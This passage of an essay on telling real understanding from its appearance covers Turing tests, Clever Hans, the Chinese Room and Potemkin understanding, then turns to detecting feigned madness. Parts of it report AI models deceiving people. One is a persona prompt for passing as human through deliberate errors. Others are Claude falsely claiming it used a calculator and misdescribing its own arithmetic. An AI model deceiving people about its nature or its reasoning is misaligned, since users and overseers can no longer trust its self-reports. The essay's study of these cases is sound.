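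Seventeen final verdicts were right, sixteen were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had publicly registered the opposite prediction before the experiment. Thirty-three decided verdicts are too few to show that Finnish judges can do no better than chance, since the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 34 to 69 per cent. But right and wrong verdicts were also nearly equal in the individual rounds, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

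The judges' most common mistake was to trust colloquial Finnish. One asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first wrote casually about not minding what others think, and the second recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge mistook the first for the human because of a missing comma and a spoken verb form. Judges relied on colloquial language in 23 rounds, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In similar games between people, by contrast, language had been the best way to catch an outsider.

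Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt. In the prompt it produced, the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be believable as an ordinary person. The instructions were to use unfinished sentences, hesitations, forgotten details and the occasional inconsistency, and to avoid "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". Turing had suggested that a machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human, and this prompt extends that idea to the whole conversation.

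In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that he had thought earlier models could act human but might not be able to work out for themselves what that requires. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out, at least when asked, though its training text may well have included accounts of earlier Turing tests. The researchers also helped it by telling it to match the length of the human's answer.

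The same kind of model doesn't pass every test. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier one among rock climbers, in which the model got the sport's slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Does it help to ask the questions?

People who come across a conversation online can usually only read it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a handicap this is by giving 109 students transcripts of earlier Turing tests in which a judge had questioned a single witness. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges, and they took the best GPT-4 witness for a human more often than they did the actual humans.

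That result suggests that asking one's own questions helps, but the original judges came from social media and the readers were psychology students, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the 2025 follow-up, Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same student population and ran the two tasks over the same period. The judges who asked the questions were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The questioners were somewhat better at spotting machines (60% against 53%) but no better at recognising people.

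Asking questions probably can help, but most judges probably don't know what to ask. A judge who spends five minutes on small talk learns little more than someone who reads the transcript.

AI judges have done worse. GPT-4o read the same transcripts as the students in the follow-up and was right 49% of the time, mainly because it judged 81% of the witnesses to be human. People do better with speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a Turing test on spoken dialogues in which human judges were 73% accurate. Nine AI judges averaged 45%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

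### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled from 36% to 73% when Jones and Bergen told it what sort of person to play. The persona changed the model's disposition but not its capacity. With the basic prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, yet nobody would conclude that the two were about equally intelligent. So failing the test is poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

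Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. They suggest that intelligence was the main obstacle to seeming human in 1950, which would explain why Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and sums. Computers are now good at both, and judges look for personality and warmth instead. Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the result, since every program needs instructions of some kind, and a developer could train a model to adopt one without being told to.

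They also deny that the models won by superficial tricks. To pass, a machine must seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, so they think stylistic tricks alone cannot win a game, though they can lose one. The Finnish games make this doubtful, because when a judge chooses a witness for a missing comma, a stylistic trick has decided the game.

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that Turing was looking for ordinary intelligence, including its ordinary mistakes. Kabbach thought models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their developers want correct answers and have little use for "machines that make mistakes". That fits how the models behaved with the basic prompt. He also expected that getting a machine to make the *right* mistakes would be a serious scientific challenge, but a page of instructions was enough for a chat of five or fifteen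 minutes.

Robert French had complained much earlier, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), that the test could detect only intelligence that was human in its details. To illustrate this, he imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. The island's philosophers decide that a thing can certainly fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. An aeroplane or a bat would fail this test.

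He supported this with questions that he believed would catch any machine. Would "Flugly" be a better surname for a glamorous film star or a better name for a child's teddy bear? How well would a grand piano serve as a wheelbarrow? Most people have never considered such questions, but they tend to answer alike because they share many associations that they couldn't explain. The interrogator could ask a sample of people the questions beforehand and then see which witness's answers matched theirs. French held that the associations come from living in a human body and a human culture, so a machine without that experience would answer wrongly.

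If French is right about where the associations come from, his questions have a high evidence ratio for being human but are almost useless for testing intelligence. Block's Martians are intelligent enough to publish in our journals, but they might well think Flugly was a good name for a film star. A judge should ask such questions to find out whether a speaker is human, but not to find out whether it can think.

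It is less clear that French's questions still catch machines. He assumed that nobody could pick up human associations without living a human life, but people leave traces of those associations throughout their writing, and language models learn from that writing. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges, who tried to tell them from people in six tasks, including word association. The gap had narrowed but not closed, so questions of French's kind may work for a while yet.

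### Should a test of intelligence reward deception?

Markus Pantsar, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, argues in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025) that requiring the machine to deceive causes errors in both directions. Successful deception need not be intelligent. Some birds lure predators away from their nests by acting injured, and biologists usually attribute this to instinct. A machine might also be highly intelligent but bad at posing as a person, a skill few developers would have any reason to teach it.

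His main example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33 per cent of its judges in 2014 that it was human. Its developers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with a pet guinea pig, so judges could excuse odd English and gaps in its knowledge as natural in a foreign child. The developers used the character to hide the program's weaknesses, whereas Turing's machine was supposed to hide how good it was at arithmetic.

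Pantsar also thinks the standard test is unfair, because the machine has to impersonate somebody and the human doesn't. Turing's paper opens with a different game, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the interrogator has to say which of the two players is the woman. On one reading of the paper, the machine then takes the man's place. Pantsar prefers that version because it compares the machine with a human who is also pretending.

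*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), by Bernardo Gonçalves of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, blames Weizenbaum for the test's reputation. In Gonçalves's account, Turing asked whether a machine could *learn* to play the game well, and expected the work to take fifty years. Weizenbaum asked in the title of a 1962 article how to make a computer *appear* intelligent, and had his main result four years later. Turing said in a 1951 broadcast that arranging a machine's education so that it simply took on a form decided in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like putting a man inside the machine. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass.

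Turing's discussion of arithmetic fits this reading poorly, because the machine that makes deliberate mistakes there has been programmed for the game. Gonçalves relies on a later passage, where Turing expects a machine that learns to develop human fallibility without special coaching. Turing seems to have held both views, perhaps because he wrote the first in answer to an objection and the second as a research plan.

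Gonçalves's rule does exclude ELIZA and Eugene Goostman. GPT-4.5 is a mixed case because it learned slang and careless spelling from human writing, much as Turing had hoped, but Jones and Bergen told it when to use them. The Finnish researchers left more of those choices to the model, but still told it that it was in a test and had to pass for human.

Gonçalves argues that Turing intended the imitation game as a thought experiment, not a practical benchmark, and that its demand for fluent conversation was a concession to critics. Turing had been content with chess until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who regarded language as the real mark of thought, raised objections. For anyone who held that view, a machine that converses like a person is an important result. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before machines could do it, that learning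 and using language required no intelligence.

This is a fair reply to people who change the standard once a machine has met it, but a weaker way to judge any particular machine. The judges in these experiments were deciding which witness was human, and they sometimes picked the one that knew less or wrote worse. Their votes are good evidence that a machine can hold an ordinary chat as a human would. Most judges didn't ask hard questions, so their votes are weak evidence of whether it could also answer those sensibly.

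Pantsar would drop the contest and introduce the machine into a working community, such as a group of mathematicians, without telling the members. Its developers would build it to do mathematics, not to pass for a mathematician. After working with it for long enough, the members would say whether they had noticed that one of their colleagues was a machine. They would still be deceived about what it is, which Pantsar accepts as necessary.

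Turing's remarks suggest why the concealment might be worth keeping. He wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our state of mind and training, and that someone who has worked out the rules of its behaviour may no longer be tempted to call it intelligent. Gonçalves thinks this is why Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. People who know that a colleague is a computer may explain away whatever it does. But a mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, so for work of that kind the machine could take part openly as a machine.

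## How can understanding be told from its appearance?

A mathematician who checks a proof can learn that the theorem is true without learning whether the author understood the proof. The author's understanding shows later, when they have to adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem or say why one of the assumptions matters. Someone who copied the proof from a book might be unable to do either.

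Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. They argue that she can't decide whether to trust it without asking, in some form, whether the model understands the disease. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark is not enough, because the model may have reached it by relying on superficial cues and her patient is unusual. She could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is trying to find out.

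Philosophers define understanding in different ways, but their definitions suggest what to look for. Someone who understands a disease knows why its symptoms occur, and can therefore say what would change if a treatment removed the cause. They can apply what they know to patients unlike any they have seen. When they give a treatment, they follow the same principles they cite to explain it. In people these abilities usually go together, so a teacher can test one and presume the others, but that presumption is much less safe for machines.

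A wrong answer can also be misleading. We don't consider adults unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject they have never encountered. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) points out that a benchmark score can't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of exposure, and that a high score may show only that the model's training text contained the material.

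### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, handle fractions and read the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf reported in September 1904 that it had found no trick, and there was none. Hans often answered correctly when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the questions.

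Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, which he described in a 1907 book translated as *Clever Hans*. In one, Hans had to tap the number on a card. He was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card, and 8% when the questioner had not. In another, Hans had to add two numbers, one whispered into his ear by von Osten and the other by Pfungst. He nearly always got the sum wrong when only he had heard both numbers, and nearly always got it right when the two men told each other their numbers.

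Hans also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. So Pfungst watched the questioners and noticed that they bent forward very slightly after asking, to look at the hoof, and Hans then began tapping. When Hans reached the number they were expecting, they relaxed, their heads rose slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose, without asking anything. He then took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of a number, and could usually tell from their heads when to stop. Most of them didn't know they were moving.

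Neither Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, nor his owner was pretending. But when the questioner knows the answer, a horse that calculates and a horse that watches people will both tap correctly. Success is about equally likely from either horse, so a thousand successful demonstrations are little better evidence of calculation than one. When nobody present knows the answer, only the horse that calculates should succeed.

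Language models can rely on cues of the same kind. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The model was reliable, but it relied partly on the names of actors who had appeared mostly in favourable reviews or mostly in unfavourable ones. Swapping one name for another often reversed the model's classification. Similarly, *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) found that larger models often answered questions about physical scenes correctly while failing the simpler subtests on which those answers should have depended.

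Pfungst kept the answer from the questioner, which removed every cue the questioner could give, even though Pfungst didn't yet know what the cue was. An examiner who doesn't know what a model has picked up from billions of pages of text can't easily do the same.

### The Chinese Room

Even Pfungst's kind of control would not help with John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle described it in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), where his main examples were programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle called that view strong AI and contrasted it with weak AI. *Do Large Language Models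 Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes weak AI as the view that the system only acts *as if* it understands.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with some Chinese writing and an English rulebook. People outside pass in more Chinese writing. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, and they identify characters only by their shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the papers they send in "stories" and "questions", and the papers he returns "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

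1. The man in the room does what a computer does when it runs the program, which is to manipulate symbols according to their shapes.
2. The man does not understand Chinese. He doesn't even know that the papers contain stories.
3. So doing what the computer does is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer therefore doesn't understand Chinese merely because it runs the program, however good its answers are.

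According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of the system that answers. The understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper, just as nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

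A defender can say that there would now be two minds in one head, and that the English-speaking one has no access to what the other understands. Searle thought this absurd, since the supposed Chinese mind would know only that one squiggle goes with another. But that assumes the point in dispute. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming their conclusion too, by taking the system to understand because it answers well. Both charges seem fair. Intuitions about the room are also hard to trust because of the amount of work involved. A language model with eight billion parameters does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A man doing one operation a second would need about 500 years to do that many.

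The *robot reply* is that the room's words have no connection to the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, it could see hamburgers and pick them up, and its word for them might then mean something to it. Searle notes that this concedes part of his case, because it admits that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes. As before, he is reporting what the man understands, not what the robot understands, so the robot reply is much stronger when combined with the systems reply.

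No conversation could test Searle's conclusion, because he stipulated that the room's answers match a native speaker's. Critics objected that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour too. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That is a reasonable answer for a philosopher of mind, but it doesn't tell an observer which signs would distinguish understanding from its appearance.

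Looking inside the machine would not settle the matter either. Block thought the memorizing machine lacked intelligence because of how it found its replies, and a different program could satisfy him. Searle thought no program could be enough by itself. In his view, understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants. He allowed that something made of other materials might have the same powers, and called this an empirical question. But so far nobody can say what those powers are, so we can't look for them in a machine.

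Šekrst stresses that Searle is concerned with the grasp of meaning, not performance, so a system might do its job superbly and still lack understanding in his sense. The doctor can leave that question open, but she needs to know whether the model's grasp of the disease will be reliable for this patient, and that reliability can affect what the model does.

### Exams written for people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of what a student could get wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams still work because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will reveal the mistake. "Keystone" is the paper's term for a minimal set of questions that no person could get entirely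 right while misunderstanding the concept.

More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A machine may interpret a concept in a way that no human does. If its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but differs elsewhere, the machine passes the exam without understanding the concept. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

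They conclude that a human exam is valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands as humans do. This is slightly too strong, because the exam would still be valid for a machine with very strange misconceptions if it happened to catch all of them. But nobody has a list of the misconceptions a machine might have, so an examiner has no good reason to assume it does.

To see how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept by judging whether an example was genuine, producing an example that met certain conditions, or editing one, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

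| Task after a correct definition | Errors, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

(For classification, where a guess is right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 100% would mean guessing. The table gives the rate before doubling.)

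In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it rhymed "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it said they do not.

The figures limit how much an observer can learn from a correct definition. If, for illustration, the models understood half the concepts and defined all of those correctly, they must also have correctly defined at least 88% of the concepts they did not understand to reach 94.2% overall. The evidence ratio of a correct definition is then at most 1/0.88, or about 1.13, which would raise an observer's probability that a model understands the concept from 50% to about 53%. The limit is looser if the models understood many more than half.

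The researchers also checked whether the models were consistent. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were inconsistent about 30% of the time. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the rate was about 2%. But a consistent model can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 made errors in 52% of the editing tasks, as many as any model in the study.

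*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. Its author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, but complains that nobody gave people the same tasks. The missing comparison is the study's main weakness, because the study claims that no human would produce such a pattern of answers and supports this with examples chosen to look like mistakes nobody would make. (The post also halves all the error rates, although in this experiment the researchers had doubled only those for classification.) The study is good evidence that a machine's ability to define a concept is a poor sign that it understands the concept, but it doesn't measure how much better a sign this is in a person.

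### Newer models

The seven models in the Potemkin study are now old, but studies from 2026 still find that models can sometimes state a concept and fail to apply it. The clearest examples come from small models.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used a set of short stories called SimpleToM. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary takes it to the till. One question is whether Mary knows about the mould, and another is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the problem. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what people knew, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Random guessing would have got half of them right, so the model must often have predicted what someone who knew about the mould would do.

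Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%. So part of the failure was that the model didn't always use the belief without a reminder, even when it could. But 63.2% is not far above guessing, and Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement does not prove that the model already had everything it needed.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text, and found almost the opposite weakness. All but one applied a rule nearly perfectly when told it, scoring at least 0.98 out of 1. When the models had to work out the rule from examples, ten of them scored between 0.46 and 0.69, even when accurate descriptions replaced the images.

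Larger models are sensitive to wording. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution to a formally worded problem every time, and GPT-5.5 found it 73% of the time. Putting the problem in scientific terms affected the Claude models more than the GPT models. A change of wording should not matter to someone who has grasped a problem's structure, but it affects people too. Many fail an abstract logic puzzle and then easily solve the same puzzle when it is about who is old enough to drink beer.

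None of these experiments repeats the Potemkin tasks on the strongest current models, so it is unclear how far those models have closed that gap.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think minds can't all be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. People usually assume such a scale when they conclude from a mistake like "out" and "soft" that whatever made it can't be very intelligent. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many kinds of goal and environment, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. Human abilities come in a pattern we are used to, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "familiar intelligence". AI has a different architecture and history, so they expect it to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things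 and poor at others that seem easy to us.

An odd error doesn't by itself show a lack of general ability. Critics of image-recognition systems have long pointed out that researchers can alter a picture imperceptibly and make a system mislabel something obvious to any person. In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues compared such systems to a Potemkin village. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply by citing later work by Ilyas and colleagues, who showed that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

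The same reasoning applies to successes. Language models do better than the average person on IQ tests. People who score well may also have other abilities, but there is no reason to expect the same correlations in a machine.

A model's scores on one kind of task can be a very poor guide to its ability on others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains an extreme example. On 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which ranked near the top for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Newer models have since appeared and may do better.

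Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is a good defence of a system's general ability, but a weak defence of its grasp of a particular concept. A model that fails 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of a concept probably grasps it weakly. Mancoridis and colleagues could accept half of the argument, because they too deny that success on an exam shows broad understanding in a machine. People might excuse every failure as strangeness, so that nothing could count against a claim of high intelligence. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that a few errors are not enough on their own to rule out high intelligence. Failures across many kinds of task would still be evidence against general ability.

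### Evidence from inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent and how the model uses them. For some questions, they can tell whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a similar sentence from its training text. To find out, the researchers built a second network that approximates the model's calculations using components that are easier to interpret, called features. Some features were active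 when a text concerned Texas, and others when the model was about to name a capital. The researchers then drew a diagram of which features activated which, and it contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

The diagram describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers ran the same sentence through the original model with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should not have produced California's capital. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, even though the shortcut was also present.

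The same method can show when a model's account of its working is fake. When the model was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly, it said it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and from the diagram it seemed to be guessing. But for the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it taking the square root of 64.

A model's explanation can also be sound in itself and still not describe what the model did. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other finds that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method works, but it isn't the one Claude used. Queloz and Beckmann also warn against dismissing the actual process as a pair of mere tricks, because two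 rough methods that correct each other can be reliable together.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. To check this, they copied part of the model's internal state while it was answering the month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, a number that would not have been there to copy if the model had looked up February directly.

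The model often gets longer intervals wrong, such as when asked which month comes twenty months after October. When the researchers copied its internal state from questions about months that it had answered wrongly, the correct sum (30 in this example) turned up in 63% of the trials. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month. Someone marking only its answers would have concluded that it couldn't do the sum.

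Queloz and Beckmann use cases like these to answer the Potemkin study. When GPT-4o rhymes "out" with "soft", it may lack any mechanism for rhyming, or it may have a good one that stayed inactive, worked from the wrong input, or lost out to a competing mechanism. We can't tell which from the poem alone. They suggest that a model understands what it is doing when it has mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject well enough to be reliable, the case at hand activates them correctly, and they control the output. On this definition, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote the poem, but it may still have had a good mechanism for rhyming.

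In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz concluded that such findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns in language. That seems right for the few tasks researchers have examined closely. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among its successes. Much of the other detailed work is on small models. Failing to find a mechanism also proves little, because Chen and colleagues found several largely separate sets of connections in GPT-2 that could each do the same task. None of this would persuade Searle, who would say that the man in the room could also carry out the Dallas–Texas–Austin steps.

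### Signs made for an audience

Some harmless snakes have evolved stripes like those of venomous ones because predators learn to treat stripes as a sign of venom and avoid them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober based their mimicry argument on this kind of case in a 2024 paper on whether robots could be conscious. A mimic has a feature that resembles something else's because of how observers respond to the resemblance. In the original, the feature reliably goes with some further property, such as venom. The mimic's feature has another explanation, so an observer can't infer the property from it without further evidence.

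They apply this to chatbots, whose developers train them to write as people do. When a person writes that they feel sad, the best explanation is usually that they do, but a chatbot's training on human writing would explain the same words whether or not it felt anything. The argument does not show that chatbots feel nothing, because a mimic may have the property it seems to fake. An experiment in 1991 showed that viceroy butterflies taste bad to birds, though biologists had long thought they were harmless imitations of the foul-tasting monarch.

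Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a closely related difficulty, which they called the gaming problem, in their 2023 essay "What Has Feelings?". Scientists who study pain in animals look for behaviour such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock. A crab can't have learned these signs from human writing, but a language model has trained on a huge amount of writing about feelings, probably including lists of such signs, and can reproduce them without intending to deceive. Andrews and Birch therefore want researchers to look for deeper features of how a system works, which it couldn't pick up just by copying what people write.

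Training a system to produce a sign makes the sign more probable when the underlying state is absent, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. This applies to understanding as well as to feelings. Textbooks are full of definitions, so a model trained on them will produce good definitions whether or not it can use them. If developers rewarded models for showing the internal patterns that researchers associate with understanding, those patterns would also become less informative.

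The arguments are weaker when a sign of an ability is hard to produce without the ability itself, as with the long sums in Levesque's example. An examiner should therefore prefer problems whose answers a model could not have read anywhere, much as Pfungst and von Osten each kept one number to himself. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended.

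## How is feigned madness told from real madness?

A chatbot can learn the outward signs of feelings from what people have written about them. Someone who wants to pass as mad has to learn the signs of madness from films, websites and perhaps the memory of a disturbed relative, and usually has much less to go on. Psychiatrists and psychologists have based most of their methods for catching feigners on how little feigners know about real madness. No laboratory test can show whether someone hears voices, so an examiner must rely on what the person says and does.

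### Malingering, factitious disorder and Ganser syndrome

Malingerers feign symptoms for an outside benefit, such as a pension, a prescription or a lighter sentence. Psychiatric manuals don't count malingering as a disorder, but they do count *factitious disorder*. People with factitious disorder also produce their symptoms on purpose, for example by contaminating a urine sample, but they do it in order to be patients. The two can look exactly alike, so an examiner has to judge which it is from what the person stands to gain. This is unreliable, because the same person may want both the nurses' attention and the pension. Feigning also differs from conversion disorder, in which people have paralysis or other symptoms that they don't produce deliberately and for which doctors can find no physical cause.

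Malingerers may also be ill, like Anscombe's poisoned man. Some exaggerate a real disorder, and others blame an accident for a complaint they had before it. Suspicion can also be mistaken. In 1943 the American general George Patton struck a soldier in a field hospital because he thought the man was shirking, but the soldier turned out to have malaria.

Ganser syndrome is harder to classify as real or feigned. The German psychiatrist Sigbert Ganser described it in 1898, after seeing it in prisoners awaiting trial in Halle. If a doctor asks how many legs a horse has, a patient might say five. Such "approximate answers" are wrong but close, which suggests the patient understood the question and may have known the right answer. Patients also seem confused and may forget who they are. They often recover within days and remember nothing of the episode.

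A prisoner who wants to look mad and has to think up a wrong answer would be expected to give one that is nearly right, so some psychiatrists have regarded Ganser syndrome as a defence against punishment. One middle-aged man with apparent Ganser syndrome wanted disability benefits after a car crash. Psychologists concluded that he was malingering because he did worse than chance on simple memory tests and was taking part in high-level sport. But doctors have reported the syndrome in people who had never been in prison, including stroke patients.

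The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, listed Ganser syndrome as a factitious disorder in its third edition and as a dissociative disorder, a disturbance of memory, identity or awareness, in its fourth. The fifth edition omits it. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what counts as deliberate. A person in a clouded state might avoid the right answer without realizing it, and it is unclear whether that would be feigning. Anscombe could leave that kind of question open about her limping dog because the facts were clear, but the facts about Ganser's patients are unclear.

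### How feigners give themselves away

The American psychologist Richard Rogers classified the ways of catching feigners into what he called detection strategies. Each is based on a way feigners tend to differ from patients, and most work because feigners don't know what patients are usually like.

One strategy is to ask about symptoms that very few patients have. A feigner can tell that a strange symptom sounds mad, but probably doesn't know how rare it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3 in 100 patients and 30 in 100 feigners claim to have it. The claim then has an evidence ratio of 0.1, which is strong evidence of feigning from a single answer. According to *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, asking about rare symptoms, or about symptoms so extreme that people seldom report them, is the most successful way to detect feigned mental disorder.

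A symptom is good evidence of feigning only if it is rare among psychiatric patients as well as healthy people. The MMPI-2-RF, a long personality questionnaire, has one scale of answers that are unusual in the general population and another of answers that are unusual even among psychiatric patients. A very ill person can score high on the first scale by answering honestly, but is less likely to do so on the second. Among people assessed for civil legal cases, a very high score on the second scale wrongly flagged only about 1% of those with genuine disorders.

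Examiners can also look for symptoms that are each common but hardly ever occur together. A feigner who chooses symptoms one at a time can get each right and still end up with a pair that almost no patient has. Avoiding this would take much more knowledge, because a list of 75 symptoms contains 2,775 pairs.

Feigners also tend to claim too many symptoms. A real disorder usually causes some symptoms and not others, but a feigner may assume that more symptoms will be more convincing. *Malingering assessment after severe traumatic brain injury in forensic psychology* tries to measure this with a checklist of ninety complaints that people rate for severity. The researchers divide a person's average rating for the complaints they say they have by their average for all ninety. On the checklist's standard scoring, from 0 to 4, the result is 90 divided by the number of complaints claimed, so someone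 who claims thirty gets 3 and someone who claims all ninety gets 1. The weakness of this method is that some people really do have a great many complaints.

Finally, an examiner can compare what people report with how they behave. A man who says he can't follow a conversation may follow the interview without difficulty. The comparison can also use information from outside the interview. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, a systematic review, describes sets of criteria that researchers use to identify malingering. One set includes a contradiction between the person's account of their symptoms and information from records or other people. Another requires an outside incentive, along with evidence from tests or the person's own account, and researchers using it also consider whether a psychiatric or neurological condition could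 fully explain the behaviour. An incentive alone is weak evidence, because honest claimants also want the money.

Vincent Gigante, a New York Mafia boss, wandered around Greenwich Village for years in a bathrobe and slippers, mumbling to himself. Psychiatrists testified that he was mentally ill, but former mobsters said he was lucid when he talked business, and in 2003 he admitted that he had been pretending. Watching him in the street for longer would not have helped much to expose the pretence, because he kept it up there.

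### From strategies to tests

In Rogers's Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms, the examiner reads out fixed questions and scores the answers separately for rare symptoms, unlikely combinations, lack of selectivity and several other signs of feigning. The examiner also compares some answers with what they see during the interview. Because everyone hears the same questions, the examiner can compare the answers with those of people already known to be patients or feigners. The interview takes time and training, so many examiners begin with a short questionnaire.

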